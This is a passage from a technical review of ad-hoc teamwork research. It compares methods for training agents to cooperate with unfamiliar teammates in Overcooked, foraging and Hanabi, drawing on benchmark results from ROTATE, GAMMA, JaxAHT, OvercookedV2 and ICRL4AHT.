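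Wang and colleagues tested this in a five-round game that either player could end early, with a 1-point penalty. ROTATE's teammates almost never ended it in any of the 341 possible situations. Teammates trained to maximise regret only from the start of the game ended it almost every time in more than a third of those situations. Adding a competence reward measured only from the start reduced this sabotage but did not eliminate it. In the larger games, adding that simpler reward recovered part of the difference in four of six tasks, so measuring competence throughout may matter less there.

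In the main comparison, Wang and colleagues gave each method the same amount of training experience and tested its ego agent with 9 to 13 held-out teammates per task. These included self-play agents, BRDiv teammates and hand-written programs. One alternative, Minimax Return, trains the ego agent with teammates that try to minimise the team's return. The table shows the percentage of food collected in foraging and the average return in Overcooked.

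| Task | ROTATE | CoMeDi | FCP | BRDiv | Minimax Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-Based Foraging | 89.5 | 85.8 | 77.9 | 77.2 | 19.0 |
| Cramped Room | 175.1 | 145.2 | 129.0 | 100.3 | 107.9 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | 168.3 | 181.6 | 175.0 | 258.6 |
| Counter Circuit | 83.2 | 71.7 | 72.1 | 44.8 | 64.6 |
| Coordination Ring | 115.5 | 111.6 | 78.3 | 66.8 | 77.9 |
| Forced Coordination | 107.0 | 103.5 | 83.1 | 87.2 | 36.3 |

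ROTATE had the highest average in five of the six tasks, although its lead over CoMeDi was small in Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. The exception was Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can make soup alone, so an agent that has learned not to depend on anyone does well. When paired with an agent that imitates human players, ROTATE led in two of the five kitchens, and no other method beat it significantly in the other three.

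Results for individual teammates fit the view that the training pool sets the limit. FCP did especially well with ordinary self-play agents, which resemble those in its own pool. In Counter Circuit, it did less well with self-play agents that had learned to pass onions across the counter, because self-play without extra rewards for passing learns to carry them around the counter instead.

Two further experiments tested the pool more directly. When ROTATE discarded its older teammates, its ego agent did worse in every task except Asymmetric Advantages. Wang and colleagues also trained a new ego agent from scratch with ROTATE's finished pool. The new agent matched the original in three tasks and did worse in Counter Circuit, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. Much of the benefit therefore carries over with the pool, but the order in which the agent meets its teammates may also matter.

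Even ROTATE's pool left large gaps. The ego agent's normalised return with its most difficult test teammate was 0.79 in foraging but between 0.34 and 0.56 in the Overcooked kitchens. Making the training teammates more cooperative did not always help. In three of the six tasks, the agent did best with unfamiliar teammates when the competence weights were moderate. ROTATE's lead may also depend on the test, since *JaxAHT* later compared the main pool-building methods and found no consistent winner.

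### Sampling new teammates from a learned space

A pool with a fixed number of policies leaves gaps between them. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, fill these gaps with an embedding that creates teammates instead of recognising them. Their method, GAMMA (Generative Agent Modeling for Multi-agent Adaptation), starts with an existing pool and records 100,000 games between its members. A variational autoencoder then learns to summarise how a player behaved in a recorded game, τ, as a vector z of 16 numbers. Training maximises

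$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid\tau)}\Big[\sum_t\log p(a_t\mid z,\tau_{<t})\Big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)$$

As in MeLIBA, q is the encoder and p is the decoder, which here predicts the player's next action from z and the game so far, $\tau_{<t}$. The KL term keeps the encoder's distributions close to a standard normal distribution. A random draw from that standard normal is then likely to land near vectors the decoder has learned to use.

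The ego agent's training no longer needs the encoder. At the start of each game, GAMMA draws a new z, and the decoder plays as that teammate for the whole game. A draw between the 80% and 20% onion carriers from the earlier example might produce the 60% cook, so the ego agent would have practised with that kind of cook before meeting one. If designers have some recordings of human play, they can also fine-tune the decoder on them and centre the draws on the region where the encoder places human players.

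Liang and colleagues applied GAMMA to pools from FCP, CoMeDi and a third method, MEP, in six Overcooked kitchens, and tested the resulting agents with an imitation of human players. In every kitchen, the agents trained with GAMMA did at least as well as those trained directly with the same pool, and the gains were largest in the two kitchens with the most possible strategies. These results come from learning curves with only one kind of test partner, so they provide little evidence of how widely the agents could adapt, though Liang and colleagues also tested the agents with people.

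GAMMA cannot generate strategies that have no basis in the original pool. In one kitchen, cooks could make onion soup or tomato soup, but mixing the ingredients could ruin the dish beyond recovery. Liang and colleagues found that CoMeDi's pool never used tomatoes. They explain that CoMeDi avoids keeping both strategies because a pair that combines them can fail in this way. GAMMA trained on this pool produced no tomato cooks either. Sampling between two good teammates may also produce a bad one, as happened with TALENTS's generated partners in Forced Coordination.

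### What a varied pool cannot do alone

Researchers who model teammates can reply that an ego agent that can't identify its partner has to follow the same policy with everyone, which is a compromise if the partners need different responses. In Predator-Prey, for instance, Gu and colleagues' memoryless policy sometimes did worse than moving at random.

The problem is easy to quantify in Rahman, Cui and Stone's payoff game. Suppose the ego agent meets three types of teammate equally often, one that always plays A, one that always plays B and one that always plays C. The table shows the agent's average payoff after training with different pools, assuming it identifies each teammate instantly.

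| Training pool | Cannot identify the teammate | Can identify the teammate |
|---|---|---|
| A player only | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| A and B players | 4.67 | 6.67 |
| A, B and C players | 4.67 | 7.33 |

An agent that can't identify its teammate can do no better than always play A, so adding teammates to the training pool doesn't improve its performance. Identification doesn't help either if the pool contains only an A player, because the agent has learned just one response. In this game, an agent that trained with two teammates and can identify them performs better than one that trained with all three but can't identify them.

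Identifying a teammate can't help if the agent has no time to do it. Wang and colleagues describe a single-step task in which two agents each fetch one of two objects and succeed only if they choose different ones. One possible teammate always takes the first object and another always takes the second. Even after training with both, the ego agent can't know which one it has met, so no policy can be a best response to both.

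In the TALENTS experiments in the Open kitchen, generating new partners and sorting them into clusters appeared to add similar amounts to the score, which suggests that the training pool and identifying the partner can both matter in a larger game.

The compromise argument is weaker against the pool-building methods as their designers tested them, because the ego agents for FCP, L-BRDiv and GAMMA all had recurrent networks and could learn to identify their partners through memory. It is still unclear whether a dedicated teammate model would add anything. Liang and colleagues briefly tried giving GAMMA's ego agent the vector z as an input, so that it could infer z when it met a new partner. This agent learned faster and reached a higher reward in the kitchen with two soups, but its performance then declined, which they think happened because it had overfitted to the encoder. The main ROTATE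 comparison does not settle the question either, because Wang and colleagues compared ways of generating teammates and left out methods designed to model them.

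## A controlled comparison of teammate models, memory and training pools

Few experiments so far isolate what a teammate model adds to an agent that already has a memory. A new method can also look better only because its designers tuned it more carefully than the alternatives. In September 2026, *JaxAHT* reported a comparison of agents with the same kind of memory, the same training time and a similar amount of tuning.

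### Equal memory, tuning and training time

JaxAHT is a software library that runs all of training on a graphics processor. It completed 300 training runs of LIAM in 126 minutes on one processor, while the original code would need an estimated 202 hours to do them one after another. This speed made it practical to tune every method.

The first experiment compared three ego agents. The simplest used PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and could learn about its teammate only through its memory. The other two added a teammate model to PPO. One used LIAM, which predicts what the teammate currently sees and does, and the other used MeLIBA, which predicts all the teammate's remaining actions and represents its own uncertainty. All three used the same recurrent architecture. Each trained with a Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) pool, whose members vary in skill,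 and separately with a CoMeDi pool, whose members vary more in their conventions.

The comparison used five tasks: Level-Based Foraging on a 7×7 and a 12×12 grid, the Overcooked kitchens Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, and Mini Hanabi, which has three colours and three ranks. The agents trained for 60 million steps in Coordination Ring and 30 million in each of the other tasks.

The held-out teammates included hand-written programs and agents trained by reinforcement learning. One hand-written forager waits for its partner to reach a food item before approaching it. Foraging and Overcooked also had teammates derived from recordings of people. For foraging, the researchers recruited 180 people online and kept 1,299 of their games.

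Before the final runs, *JaxAHT* tuned each agent's hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate. It tried up to 140 combinations per method and task and chose the one that did best with a separate set of validation teammates. With 140 random combinations, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one is among the best 5% of possible combinations, however many hyperparameters a method has. *JaxAHT* then trained each agent five times with different random seeds.

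The tuning runs used only FCP teammates and were much shorter than the final runs, at 15 million steps in Coordination Ring and 7 million elsewhere. The chosen settings may therefore favour fast learning over final performance, and may suit the FCP pool better than the CoMeDi pool. All three agents were tuned this way, but it could have put a teammate model that takes longer to become useful at a disadvantage.

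### Where the teammate models helped

| Task | LIAM compared with PPO | MeLIBA compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 7×7 and 12×12 | About the same | About the same |
| Mini Hanabi | Markedly worse | Markedly worse |
| Cramped Room | Better | Substantially better |
| Coordination Ring | No gain | Substantially better |

MeLIBA's results in Overcooked are good evidence that a teammate model can help an agent that already has a well-tuned memory. But as with LIAM and POAM, the extra training data may explain part of the gain. The size of the gain is hard to judge because *JaxAHT* shows these scores only in a chart. The main text reports MeLIBA's advantage with both training pools, but the chart's caption links the benefit of teammate models to the CoMeDi pool.

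The foraging result differs from the original LIAM experiments, where LIAM did better than an agent with memory alone. Papoudakis and colleagues used a larger grid and gave the ego agent a much narrower view than its teammate, so predicting the teammate's observations could help it locate food. Such predictions are less useful on a smaller grid. Papoudakis and colleagues also tested LIAM with familiar teammates, while JaxAHT used held-out ones.

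The study covered only two modelling methods. ODITS, PACE and TALENTS train their teammate models differently, so they might not show the same pattern. All five tasks were small, and *JaxAHT* lists continuous control and more complex roles as gaps for future work.

### No pool-building method won everywhere

A second experiment compared ways of producing training teammates. FCP, BRDiv, L-BRDiv and CoMeDi each built a fixed pool, and a PPO ego agent then trained with it. ROTATE, TrajeDi and COLE trained the teammates and the ego agent together. TrajeDi rewards a population for producing varied sequences of play, while COLE repeatedly adds a strategy that works better with the partners that are hardest for its population. Every method had 390 million training steps in Coordination Ring and 195 million in the other tasks, including the steps used to create the teammates.

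ROTATE, FCP and CoMeDi were the strongest overall, and each came first in at least one task. COLE was often the weakest. FCP and TrajeDi did surprisingly well, given that several later methods were designed to overcome their limitations. *JaxAHT* suggests that earlier comparisons may have controlled computing effort less carefully.

Tuning could also explain some of the earlier differences. In Cramped Room, changing the hyperparameters alone produced a wide range of returns. An earlier version of *JaxAHT* reported that preliminary experiments had reproduced the established ranking of methods, but the later, tuned comparison produced no consistent ranking.

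The choice of test teammates may have helped some methods. COLE did best with teammates from ordinary joint training, which probably resembled its own population. FCP's pool also comes from ordinary joint training, and some of the other test teammates came from CoMeDi, BRDiv and L-BRDiv. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) warn in *ZSC-Eval* that generating training and test partners with the same method makes them similar and the results less reliable. This could have favoured FCP and CoMeDi even though none of the test teammates appeared in training.

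The methods that built a fixed pool did notably worse on the 12×12 foraging grid than on the 7×7 grid, while the others did about equally well on both. The researchers infer that building a pool in advance works less well in larger environments. But a fixed pool can't be the whole explanation, because the ego agents in the first experiment also trained with fixed pools from FCP and CoMeDi, and their performance held up on the larger grid.

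The study doesn't show whether a better teammate model or a better pool matters more. It tested LIAM and MeLIBA with only two pools and used plain PPO for all the others, so it is unknown whether, for example, MeLIBA would improve an agent trained with ROTATE's teammates.

### Whether complementary roles explain the gains

*JaxAHT* suggests that teammate models help when partners must take complementary roles. If one cook carries onions, the other should handle plates, so the ego agent's best response changes sharply with its teammate's role. The paper suggests that this is difficult to learn without an embedding, whereas in foraging and Mini Hanabi, memory may already capture what the agent needs to know. It offers this as a hypothesis to explain the results and does not test it separately.

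They cite Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, who studied when cooks divide the work and when each does every job. Their prediction depends on how much faster two cooks could finish if both did the whole task in parallel:

$$S=\frac{1}{\sum_i f_i/s_i}$$

Here $f_i$ is the share of the work in subtask i. With two cooks, $s_i$ is 2 if both can do the subtask at once and 1 if only one can. If half the work needs a pot and both cooks can do the rest at the same time, S is 1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/2), or about 1.33, with one pot and 2 with two pots. The cooks have more reason to specialise when there is only one pot, because working in parallel gains them less.

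Mieczkowski and colleagues measured specialisation by comparing how often each cook did each job, on a scale from 0 (identical mixes of jobs) to 1 (no overlap). In the first set of kitchens, cooks tended to specialise more when S was low, but the correlation was only moderate. In larger kitchens, they often specialised even when working in parallel should have been faster. The experiments show when roles emerge among cooks that trained together, but they don't test whether an embedding helps with an unfamiliar partner.

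A kitchen that requires roles may not require a teammate model either. Modeling a teammate's role helps only if different teammates take different roles in the same position. In Forced Coordination, each cook can reach only part of the kitchen, so the ego agent's position largely determines its role. *JaxAHT* left this kitchen out because Wang, Zhang and colleagues had found little difference between the methods there.

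Hanabi is a more serious problem for the hypothesis, because LIAM and MeLIBA did worse than PPO there even though the best response can also change sharply with the teammate's hint conventions. For the hypothesis to hold, complementary roles would have to be easier to model than conventions. Alternatively, MeLIBA may have been a poor fit for Hanabi because it assumes full observability, which the game lacks.

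Other experiments give mixed support for the role hypothesis. Zintgraf and colleagues' results fit it: MeLIBA beat an agent with memory alone in Treasure Hunt, where partners do best by collecting different colours of coin. Taylor-Davies and colleagues, however, found that predicting a teammate's actions in foraging helped more as they removed information about the teammate's goals. In another game, two agents had to meet in the same corner to earn the higher reward. The best corner depended on the teammate's goals, but action prediction made no discernible difference. They suggest that the teammate's movements already revealed its goals.

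A teammate model may therefore help most when the ego agent needs information that it can't easily infer from the current situation. That could explain the Overcooked results, because the ego agent observes the whole kitchen but not its partner's plan. It doesn't explain the Mini Hanabi results, where more is hidden but the teammate models reduced performance.

The role hypothesis also leaves the gap between MeLIBA and LIAM unexplained. A possible reason is that MeLIBA is trained to predict a teammate's later actions, while LIAM's training covers only the current step. When a cook takes one step to the left, it could be heading for the onions or the plates, but its actions over the next 50 steps will usually reveal its role. Testing a version of MeLIBA that predicts only the current step would show how much this difference matters.

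Researchers could test the role hypothesis in Overcooked by changing the number of pots and nothing else in the kitchen. JaxAHT already includes hand-written cooks that carry only onions, cooks that handle only plates, and cooks that do everything. PPO and MeLIBA could each train with a mixture of the two specialists, and separately with several cooks that do everything. If the hypothesis is right, MeLIBA's lead should be largest with one pot and a mixture of specialists, and shrink or disappear with cooks that do everything. Repeating the test with part of the kitchen hidden would show whether missing information also matters.

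### How prediction could interfere with reward

The *JaxAHT* researchers also suggest that learning to predict the teammate can conflict with learning to earn reward, which might explain the poor results in Mini Hanabi. Suppose that both objectives train the same network weights. Let $g_R$ be the direction of change that raises the return fastest, and $g_P$ the direction that improves the predictions fastest. If training gives prediction a weight of λ, a small step of size α changes the return by approximately

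$$\alpha\big(\lVert g_R\rVert^2+\lambda\,g_R\cdot g_P\big)$$

The second term is negative when the two directions conflict. For example, if $g_R$ is (1, 0) and $g_P$ is (−3, 1), a λ of 0.1 raises the return by 0.7α, compared with α when the agent trains on reward alone. A λ of 0.5 improves the predictions but lowers the return by 0.5α.

The two objectives can conflict in this way only if they update the same weights. Papoudakis et al. and Zintgraf et al. kept reward gradients out of their encoders, and if the JaxAHT versions do the same, this conflict can't occur.

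A separate encoder could still make the policy harder to train. The policy takes the encoder's embedding as an input, and the embedding's meaning changes as the encoder learns. An embedding value that indicates an onion carrier early in training might later indicate a plate carrier, and the policy would have to adjust. The embedding may also contain details that the policy has to learn to ignore.

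Researchers could separate these explanations by training a new policy in Mini Hanabi with a fully trained, frozen encoder. If the new policy matched PPO, changes in the embedding during training probably caused the original problem. If it still did worse, the embedding itself probably distracts the policy or lacks information it needs.

### When a generalist beats the estimated best response

Some ego agents in *JaxAHT* earned higher returns than the estimated best response. No agent can beat a true best response, so those estimates must have been too low.

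For most teammates, the researchers trained a PPO agent with that teammate alone. They then tested every teammate with all of these agents and took each teammate's highest return as its estimate. For some hand-written foragers, they could program an optimal partner, so those values were exact.

The researchers think the generalists did better because they had learned useful skills from other teammates. Some teammates are hard to learn with from scratch. If a forager never approaches food until its partner is in place, an untrained agent may rarely succeed with it. An agent that has learned to cooperate with easier partners is more likely to be in the right place. The generalists also trained for longer. Each single-teammate agent trained for 10 million steps, compared with at least 30 million for the ego agents in the main experiments.

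Underestimating the best-response return for a teammate makes the normalised returns with that teammate too high and gives them extra weight in an average, which can change the ranking of two agents. Suppose the true best response earns 200 with each of teammates A and B. Agent X earns 150 with A and 100 with B, while agent Y earns 110 with A and 150 with B.

| Best-response value used for teammate A | X's average normalised return | Y's average normalised return |
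|---|---|---|
| 200, the true value | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 120, an estimate that is too low | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 150, after raising the estimate to X's return | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Y is the better agent on average, but the low estimate puts X ahead. The researchers corrected their estimates by raising each one to the highest return that any agent had earned with that teammate, as in the last row. This prevents scores above 1, but the estimate can still be too low, and X stays narrowly ahead in this example.

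These errors can't change which agent did best with a given teammate, because every agent's return is divided by the same number. They are more likely to matter when the averages are close, as they were for the three ego agents in foraging. Other studies could have the same problem. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, who proposed this way of scoring agents, also use PPO to approximate the best responses.

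Bad estimates of the best response's return can affect training as well as testing. ROTATE looks for teammates with which the ego agent falls far short of the best response. If a teammate is hard to learn with, the estimated return may be too low, which makes the ego agent's shortfall look small, and ROTATE could pass over a useful teammate. *JaxAHT* suggests that future studies start best-response training from an agent that can already cooperate with many teammates.

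## How adaptation holds up with teammates unlike the training pool

All the test teammates in JaxAHT were held out from training. But a held-out teammate may be nearly identical to one in the training pool or very different from all of them, so two good results with held-out teammates may not show the same ability to adapt.

### How far a test is from training

One way to compare tests is by how the experimenters produced the test teammates. The table starts with those closest to the training pool.

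| Test teammates | Earlier results |
|---|---|
| The same policies as in training | LIAM, PLASTIC-Policy, MeLIBA and RecBayes in their original tests |
| New policies from the same source, such as new seeds of one algorithm | POAM with new seeds, ODITS with teams held back from its collection, PACE with familiar recipes but new habits, recurrent Overcooked agents with new working speeds |
| Policies from a different training method | POAM with two algorithms missing from its pool, TALENTS with the FCP and MEP pools |
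| Hand-written programs, after training with learned policies | L-BRDiv's tests, and some of those for ROTATE and JaxAHT |
| Unfamiliar teammates in a new layout or task | None of these methods |

How unfamiliar a teammate is depends on the training pool as well as on the teammate. Barrett and colleagues built their library of pursuit teammates from student-written programs, so another student's program was similar to those in the library. The same program would be much less similar to a pool of agents trained by reinforcement learning.

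How much teammates differ from the training pool is only a rough guide to how hard they are to work with. In Overcooked, a scripted agent that makes soup alone is an easy partner even if its methods are unusual, whereas in Hanabi it can be almost impossible to work with an agent trained by a familiar algorithm from a new random seed.

### Three reasons for failure

An ego agent may fail with an unfamiliar teammate because its encoder maps that teammate to the wrong representation. This happened when the type library classified the 60% onion carrier as an 80% carrier with high confidence.

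The ego agent may also lack a good response to the teammate, even with a perfect representation of it. GPAT, the method that Nigam describes, isolates this failure because it has no encoder. It stores policies learned with earlier teams, along with estimates of how much each of the ego agent's actions adds to the team's reward. At every step, it takes the action with the highest estimate from any stored policy. GPAT can coordinate with new teams if its library contains some relevant skills, but can struggle if it contains none.

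Finally, the ego agent may never observe the differences between teammates that matter for adaptation. In PACE's divided kitchen, if the ego agent stays in the upper half, no encoder could infer from the interaction history which recipe its teammate prefers.

These losses add up to the total shortfall. Let $J^*$ be the best response's return and J the ego agent's actual return. $J_{\text{told}}$ is what the ego agent could earn with the responses it has learned if it knew exactly who its teammate was. $J_{\text{ideal}}$ is what it could earn with those responses if it interpreted its own history perfectly. Then

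$$J^*-J=(J^*-J_{\text{told}})+(J_{\text{told}}-J_{\text{ideal}})+(J_{\text{ideal}}-J)$$

Suppose the four returns, from $J^*$ down to J, are 200, 150, 130 and 90. The ego agent loses 50 points because it lacks a good response, 20 because the evidence is missing or comes too late, and 40 because its encoder misreads the evidence. A better encoder could recover at most 40 of the 110 points. Most experiments report J and sometimes an estimate of $J^*$, which isn't enough to separate these causes.

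### Unfamiliar situations in Overcooked

An agent can lack a response to a new teammate because training never showed it the situations that teammate creates, even when conventions play no part. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a bulb. Bob has to guess the animal from the bulb. Whichever button Alice presses, the bulb is odd-numbered for one animal and even-numbered for the other, so Bob could always guess correctly. But after self-play, Bob fails with other Alices because he has seen only the bulbs that his own partner lights. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random guessed correctly with every Alice.

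Gessler and colleagues saw similar failures when they played Overcooked with Carroll and colleagues' agents. If a person left plates on several counters, the agents might stand in a corner or repeatedly pick up and put down an onion, even though they could do every step of making soup.

To measure the effect, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents by self-play, paired them with each other, and saved every tenth state from those games. The agents then started their self-play episodes from the saved states, and the researchers repeated the process ten times. Each agent practised in situations created by unfamiliar partners without ever training with those partners. The table shows the agents' average scores with copies of themselves and with the other nine agents.

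| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: copies / others | With saved states: copies / others |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 259 / 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 / 278 | 277 / 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 269 / 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 200 / 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 184 / 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that these kitchens mostly test whether agents can cope with unfamiliar states and are therefore unsuitable for measuring coordination with strangers. The evidence is strongest in Forced Coordination, where the gap almost disappeared. Gaps of 71 points in Coordination Ring and 44 in Counter Circuit remained, so conventions may still matter there. Because the saved states came from games between the same ten agents used in the test, each agent had practised in situations created by its future partners. Entirely new partners would have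 been a harder test.

Many of the results for teammate embeddings come from these kitchens. Higher scores there after training with a more varied pool do not show that the ego agent has become better at reading its teammate, since such a pool also exposes it to more situations. MeLIBA's lead over PPO in JaxAHT is harder to attribute to this exposure, because both agents trained with the same pools.

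OvercookedV2 is Gessler and colleagues' replacement for the old game. Each agent sees only the area around it, the recipe changes, and often only one agent can see which recipe to cook. The layouts test different ways of sharing that information:

- In Grounded Coordination, an agent can press a button that shows the recipe to both agents but costs points.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no button. The agents see only whether a delivery was correct, so they have to settle on signals during the game.
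- In Demo Cook, there is neither a button nor feedback. One agent has to infer the recipe from the ingredients that the other puts in the pot.

Saved states helped a lot in one of the six new layouts and little or not at all in the others. Gessler and colleagues called for new algorithms that could adapt online. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) found that general-purpose language models could already do well in these layouts. They gave each model the rules of the game and up to two hours to write a program that would cooperate with independently written partners. The model could test the program only by pairing it with copies of itself. The finished program played without consulting the language model.

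The table shows average scores with partners from other runs of the same method. The last column gives the range across four models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Layout | Self-play | Saved states | Other-Play | FCP | Programs by language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 | 129 to 137 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 | 130 to 150 |
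| Test-Time Simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 | 155 to 172 |
| Test-Time Wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 | 120 to 218 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 | 174 to 197 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 | 162 to 211 |

Programs written by different models also worked together better than agents from any earlier method did with each other. Some programs predicted their partner's responses, signalled a convention and switched to another if the partner did not follow it. Prior knowledge of the benchmark may have helped, since two of the models could name all six layouts. But GPT-6 Astra could name none, and its programs still beat every earlier method. The programs also did well in two layouts that Chirra and colleagues designed themselves.

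These results show that a program can adapt to unfamiliar teammates without a learned embedding. However, those teammates were unusually helpful because they were also designed to cooperate with unknown partners. The results may not extend to teammates that have fixed habits and don't try to form a convention.

### How ICRL4AHT works

*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* provides such a test with ICRL4AHT, a benchmark built on OvercookedV2. In-context reinforcement learning uses a sequence model, usually a transformer, that reads a record of its recent episodes and should play better as the record grows. Its weights stay fixed, so the model has to learn about its teammate from the record.

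The benchmark's researchers tested two methods. Algorithm Distillation (AD) learns from recordings of an ordinary reinforcement learning agent as it improves from beginner to expert. The transformer predicts each action $a_t$ from the record so far, $h_t$, which covers several episodes:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{AD}}=-\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\log p(a_t\mid h_t)\Big]$$

Later episodes in these recordings are usually better than earlier ones. A transformer that has learned this pattern should continue it when given a record of its own play, acting slightly better than before.

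The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) replaces $a_t$ in this loss with $a_t^*$, the action that a fully trained agent would take in the same situation with the same teammate. DPT therefore learns to predict the expert's action directly from the record of the teammate's behavior, rather than to imitate improvement as AD does.

The training pool contained 80 teammates from FCP, BRDiv, L-BRDiv and CoMeDi. For each teammate, the researchers trained a PPO agent from scratch and recorded 1,024 parallel games throughout its training. They kept the 128 recordings per teammate that best combined high final returns with large improvements, which came to about 150 million steps in total.

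All the test teammates were hand-written. There were four families, with five versions of each:

- Recipe-aware cooks keep track of the current recipe but contribute little without help.
- Territorial cooks stay in one part of the kitchen. Their settings can also make them block passages, hoard items or hardly move.
- Assembly-line cooks specialise in fetching ingredients or in plating and serving, or switch between the two.
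- Greedy cooks do whichever job looks most valuable and can finish dishes alone.

The learned and hand-written cooks chose different actions in more than half of the sampled situations, but this doesn't show that they needed different responses from a teammate.

In the first track, the ego agent played with these cooks in six familiar layouts. The second track used new layouts: a version of Asymmetric Advantages where only the right side displays the recipe, and a version of Cramped Room with the pot and serving area swapped. Because the second track changes both the teammates and the layout, it doesn't measure how well the methods would do in a new layout with familiar teammates.

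### Results with hand-written teammates

With new teammates in familiar layouts, AD averaged 8.1 points, while DPT and an ego agent that acted at random both averaged 7.4. In new layouts, AD averaged 2.6, DPT 6.9 and the random agent 8.0. Each ego agent played 100 episodes with each teammate, but its returns hardly changed from the first 20 episodes to the last 20.

The researchers then tried several possible remedies:

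| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Adding the teammate's actions to the record | AD rose from −7.9 to −3.6 and DPT from −15.9 to −11.8 in Test-Time Wide, with little change in two other layouts |
| Extending the record from 500 steps to as many as 10,000 | Some gains, but none that changed the overall result in the hardest layouts |
| Using a larger transformer and training it for longer | Modest gains with new teammates and smaller ones in new layouts |
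| Giving AD a recurrent memory instead of a transformer | Changes of less than 1.5 points in each of four layouts |
| Also training the model to predict the next observation | Modest gains in familiar layouts, but still weak in new ones |

The first remedy, providing the hidden actions, helps show whether the interaction revealed enough about the teammate. It should have helped much more if hidden actions had been the main problem. The researchers conclude that the models can't make good use of the evidence they receive.

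They also tested AD and DPT with learned teammates held out of training. Returns were moderately higher than with the hand-written cooks, but the models still improved little during play. The unfamiliar design of the hand-written cooks therefore can't fully explain the lack of adaptation.

### Whether a better response was possible

The scores depended on the teammate more than the averages show. The table combines four of the six familiar layouts because their results followed almost the same pattern.

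| Layout | Teammates | AD | DPT | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four familiar layouts | Recipe-aware and territorial | 0 | 0 | −5 to 0 |
| Four familiar layouts | Assembly-line | 10 to 12 | 10 to 12 | 5 to 11 |
| Four familiar layouts | Greedy | 40 | 40 | 35 to 40 |
| Test-Time Wide | All four families | −7.9 | −15.9 | 0.0 |
| Demo Cook Wide | All four families | 5.5 | 9.1 | 0.2 |
| Asymmetric Advantages (new version) | All four families | 4.4 | 13.2 | 11.7 |
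| Cramped Room (new version) | All four families | 0.8 | 0.6 | 4.3 |

In the first four layouts, the score seems to have depended almost entirely on the teammate. The team scored 40 per episode with a greedy cook, which is two correct dishes at 20 points each, and 0 with a recipe-aware or territorial cook. The paper does not report a best response to any of these cooks, so it is unclear whether a 0 was a failure or the most any agent could have earned with that teammate. A score of 40 roughly matches what the fully trained PPO agents earned with their own teammates, but it may not be the maximum either. If no better response existed, even a perfectly adaptive agent would have produced a flat curve.

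The failures in two other layouts are much clearer. In Test-Time Wide, DPT averaged −23.4 with recipe-aware cooks, while random play scored 0. Each wrong dish carries a 20-point penalty, so DPT delivered more than one wrong dish per episode on average. Delivering nothing would have scored higher, but DPT did not learn this in 100 episodes. In the new version of Cramped Room, random play scored 17.9 with greedy cooks, compared with 3.3 for AD and 2.3 for DPT. AD and DPT were probably getting in the cooks' way.

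AD and DPT tie with random play in familiar layouts largely because of Test-Time Wide. Without that layout, AD would average 11.3 and DPT 12.0, slightly ahead of random play at 8.9, but neither method would improve during play even then.

The training pool may also have had too few less skilled teammates, because the researchers discarded candidates whose average return was below 20. Strouse and colleagues found that an FCP agent does much worse with several kinds of held-out partner if its pool lacks less skilled teammates. AD and DPT may therefore have had no good response to a cook that contributes little, even if they could recognise one.

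### Learning from recordings and learning by playing

AD and DPT learned entirely from recordings, without experiencing the consequences of their own mistakes, so a single bad action could take them into situations the recordings didn't cover. Recurrent agents that learned by playing did adapt in Mon-Williams and colleagues' kitchens and in Weis and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, but with much simpler teammates. ICRL4AHT did not test such an agent with its 80 teammates.

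The recordings may also have been a poor source of information about teammates. Each PPO agent began with no knowledge of the game, so much of its improvement came from learning to cook, which it would have needed with any teammate. It also learned from 1,024 games at once, while AD's record covered only one of them, so most of the evidence behind each improvement was missing.

The standard record was also short, at 500 steps, or five episodes, while a full learning history contained 146 episodes. If a PPO agent's return rose steadily from 0 to 40 over that history, it would improve by only about 1.4 points in five episodes, which is easy to miss amid the normal variation in returns. A record of 10,000 steps covers 100 episodes and largely removes this problem, but it did not produce strong adaptation in the hardest layouts.

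One method, an offline version of the AMAGO agent, learned to maximise return instead of imitating actions. It averaged 8.3 with new teammates and 3.4 in new layouts, much like AD. The imitation objective is therefore unlikely to be the only problem, but AMAGO learned from the same recordings, so the result doesn't show whether learning by playing would have helped.

Two more baselines would make the benchmark much more informative. A recurrent PPO agent trained by playing with all 80 teammates would show how much the recordings matter. A separate PPO agent trained with each hand-written cook would approximate the best response to that cook and show which zero scores were avoidable.

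### Adapting by further training in Hanabi

An agent can also adapt by updating its weights as it plays with a new partner. This can give it a response it never learned in training, which an embedding alone can't do. Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, measured how quickly Hanabi agents could adapt in this way. They define adaptation regret as

$$\sum_{k}\big(J^{*}-J_k\big)$$

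where $J^*$ is the best-response score with the partner and $J_k$ is the agent's score at point k of the further training. Suppose the best response scores 24. An agent that scores 4, 12 and 20 at three points has a regret of 36, while an agent that stays at 14 has a regret of 30. The second agent looks better even though it hasn't adapted at all, because the measure also rewards a good start. If both agents stayed at their latest scores, the first would have the lower regret after two more measurements.

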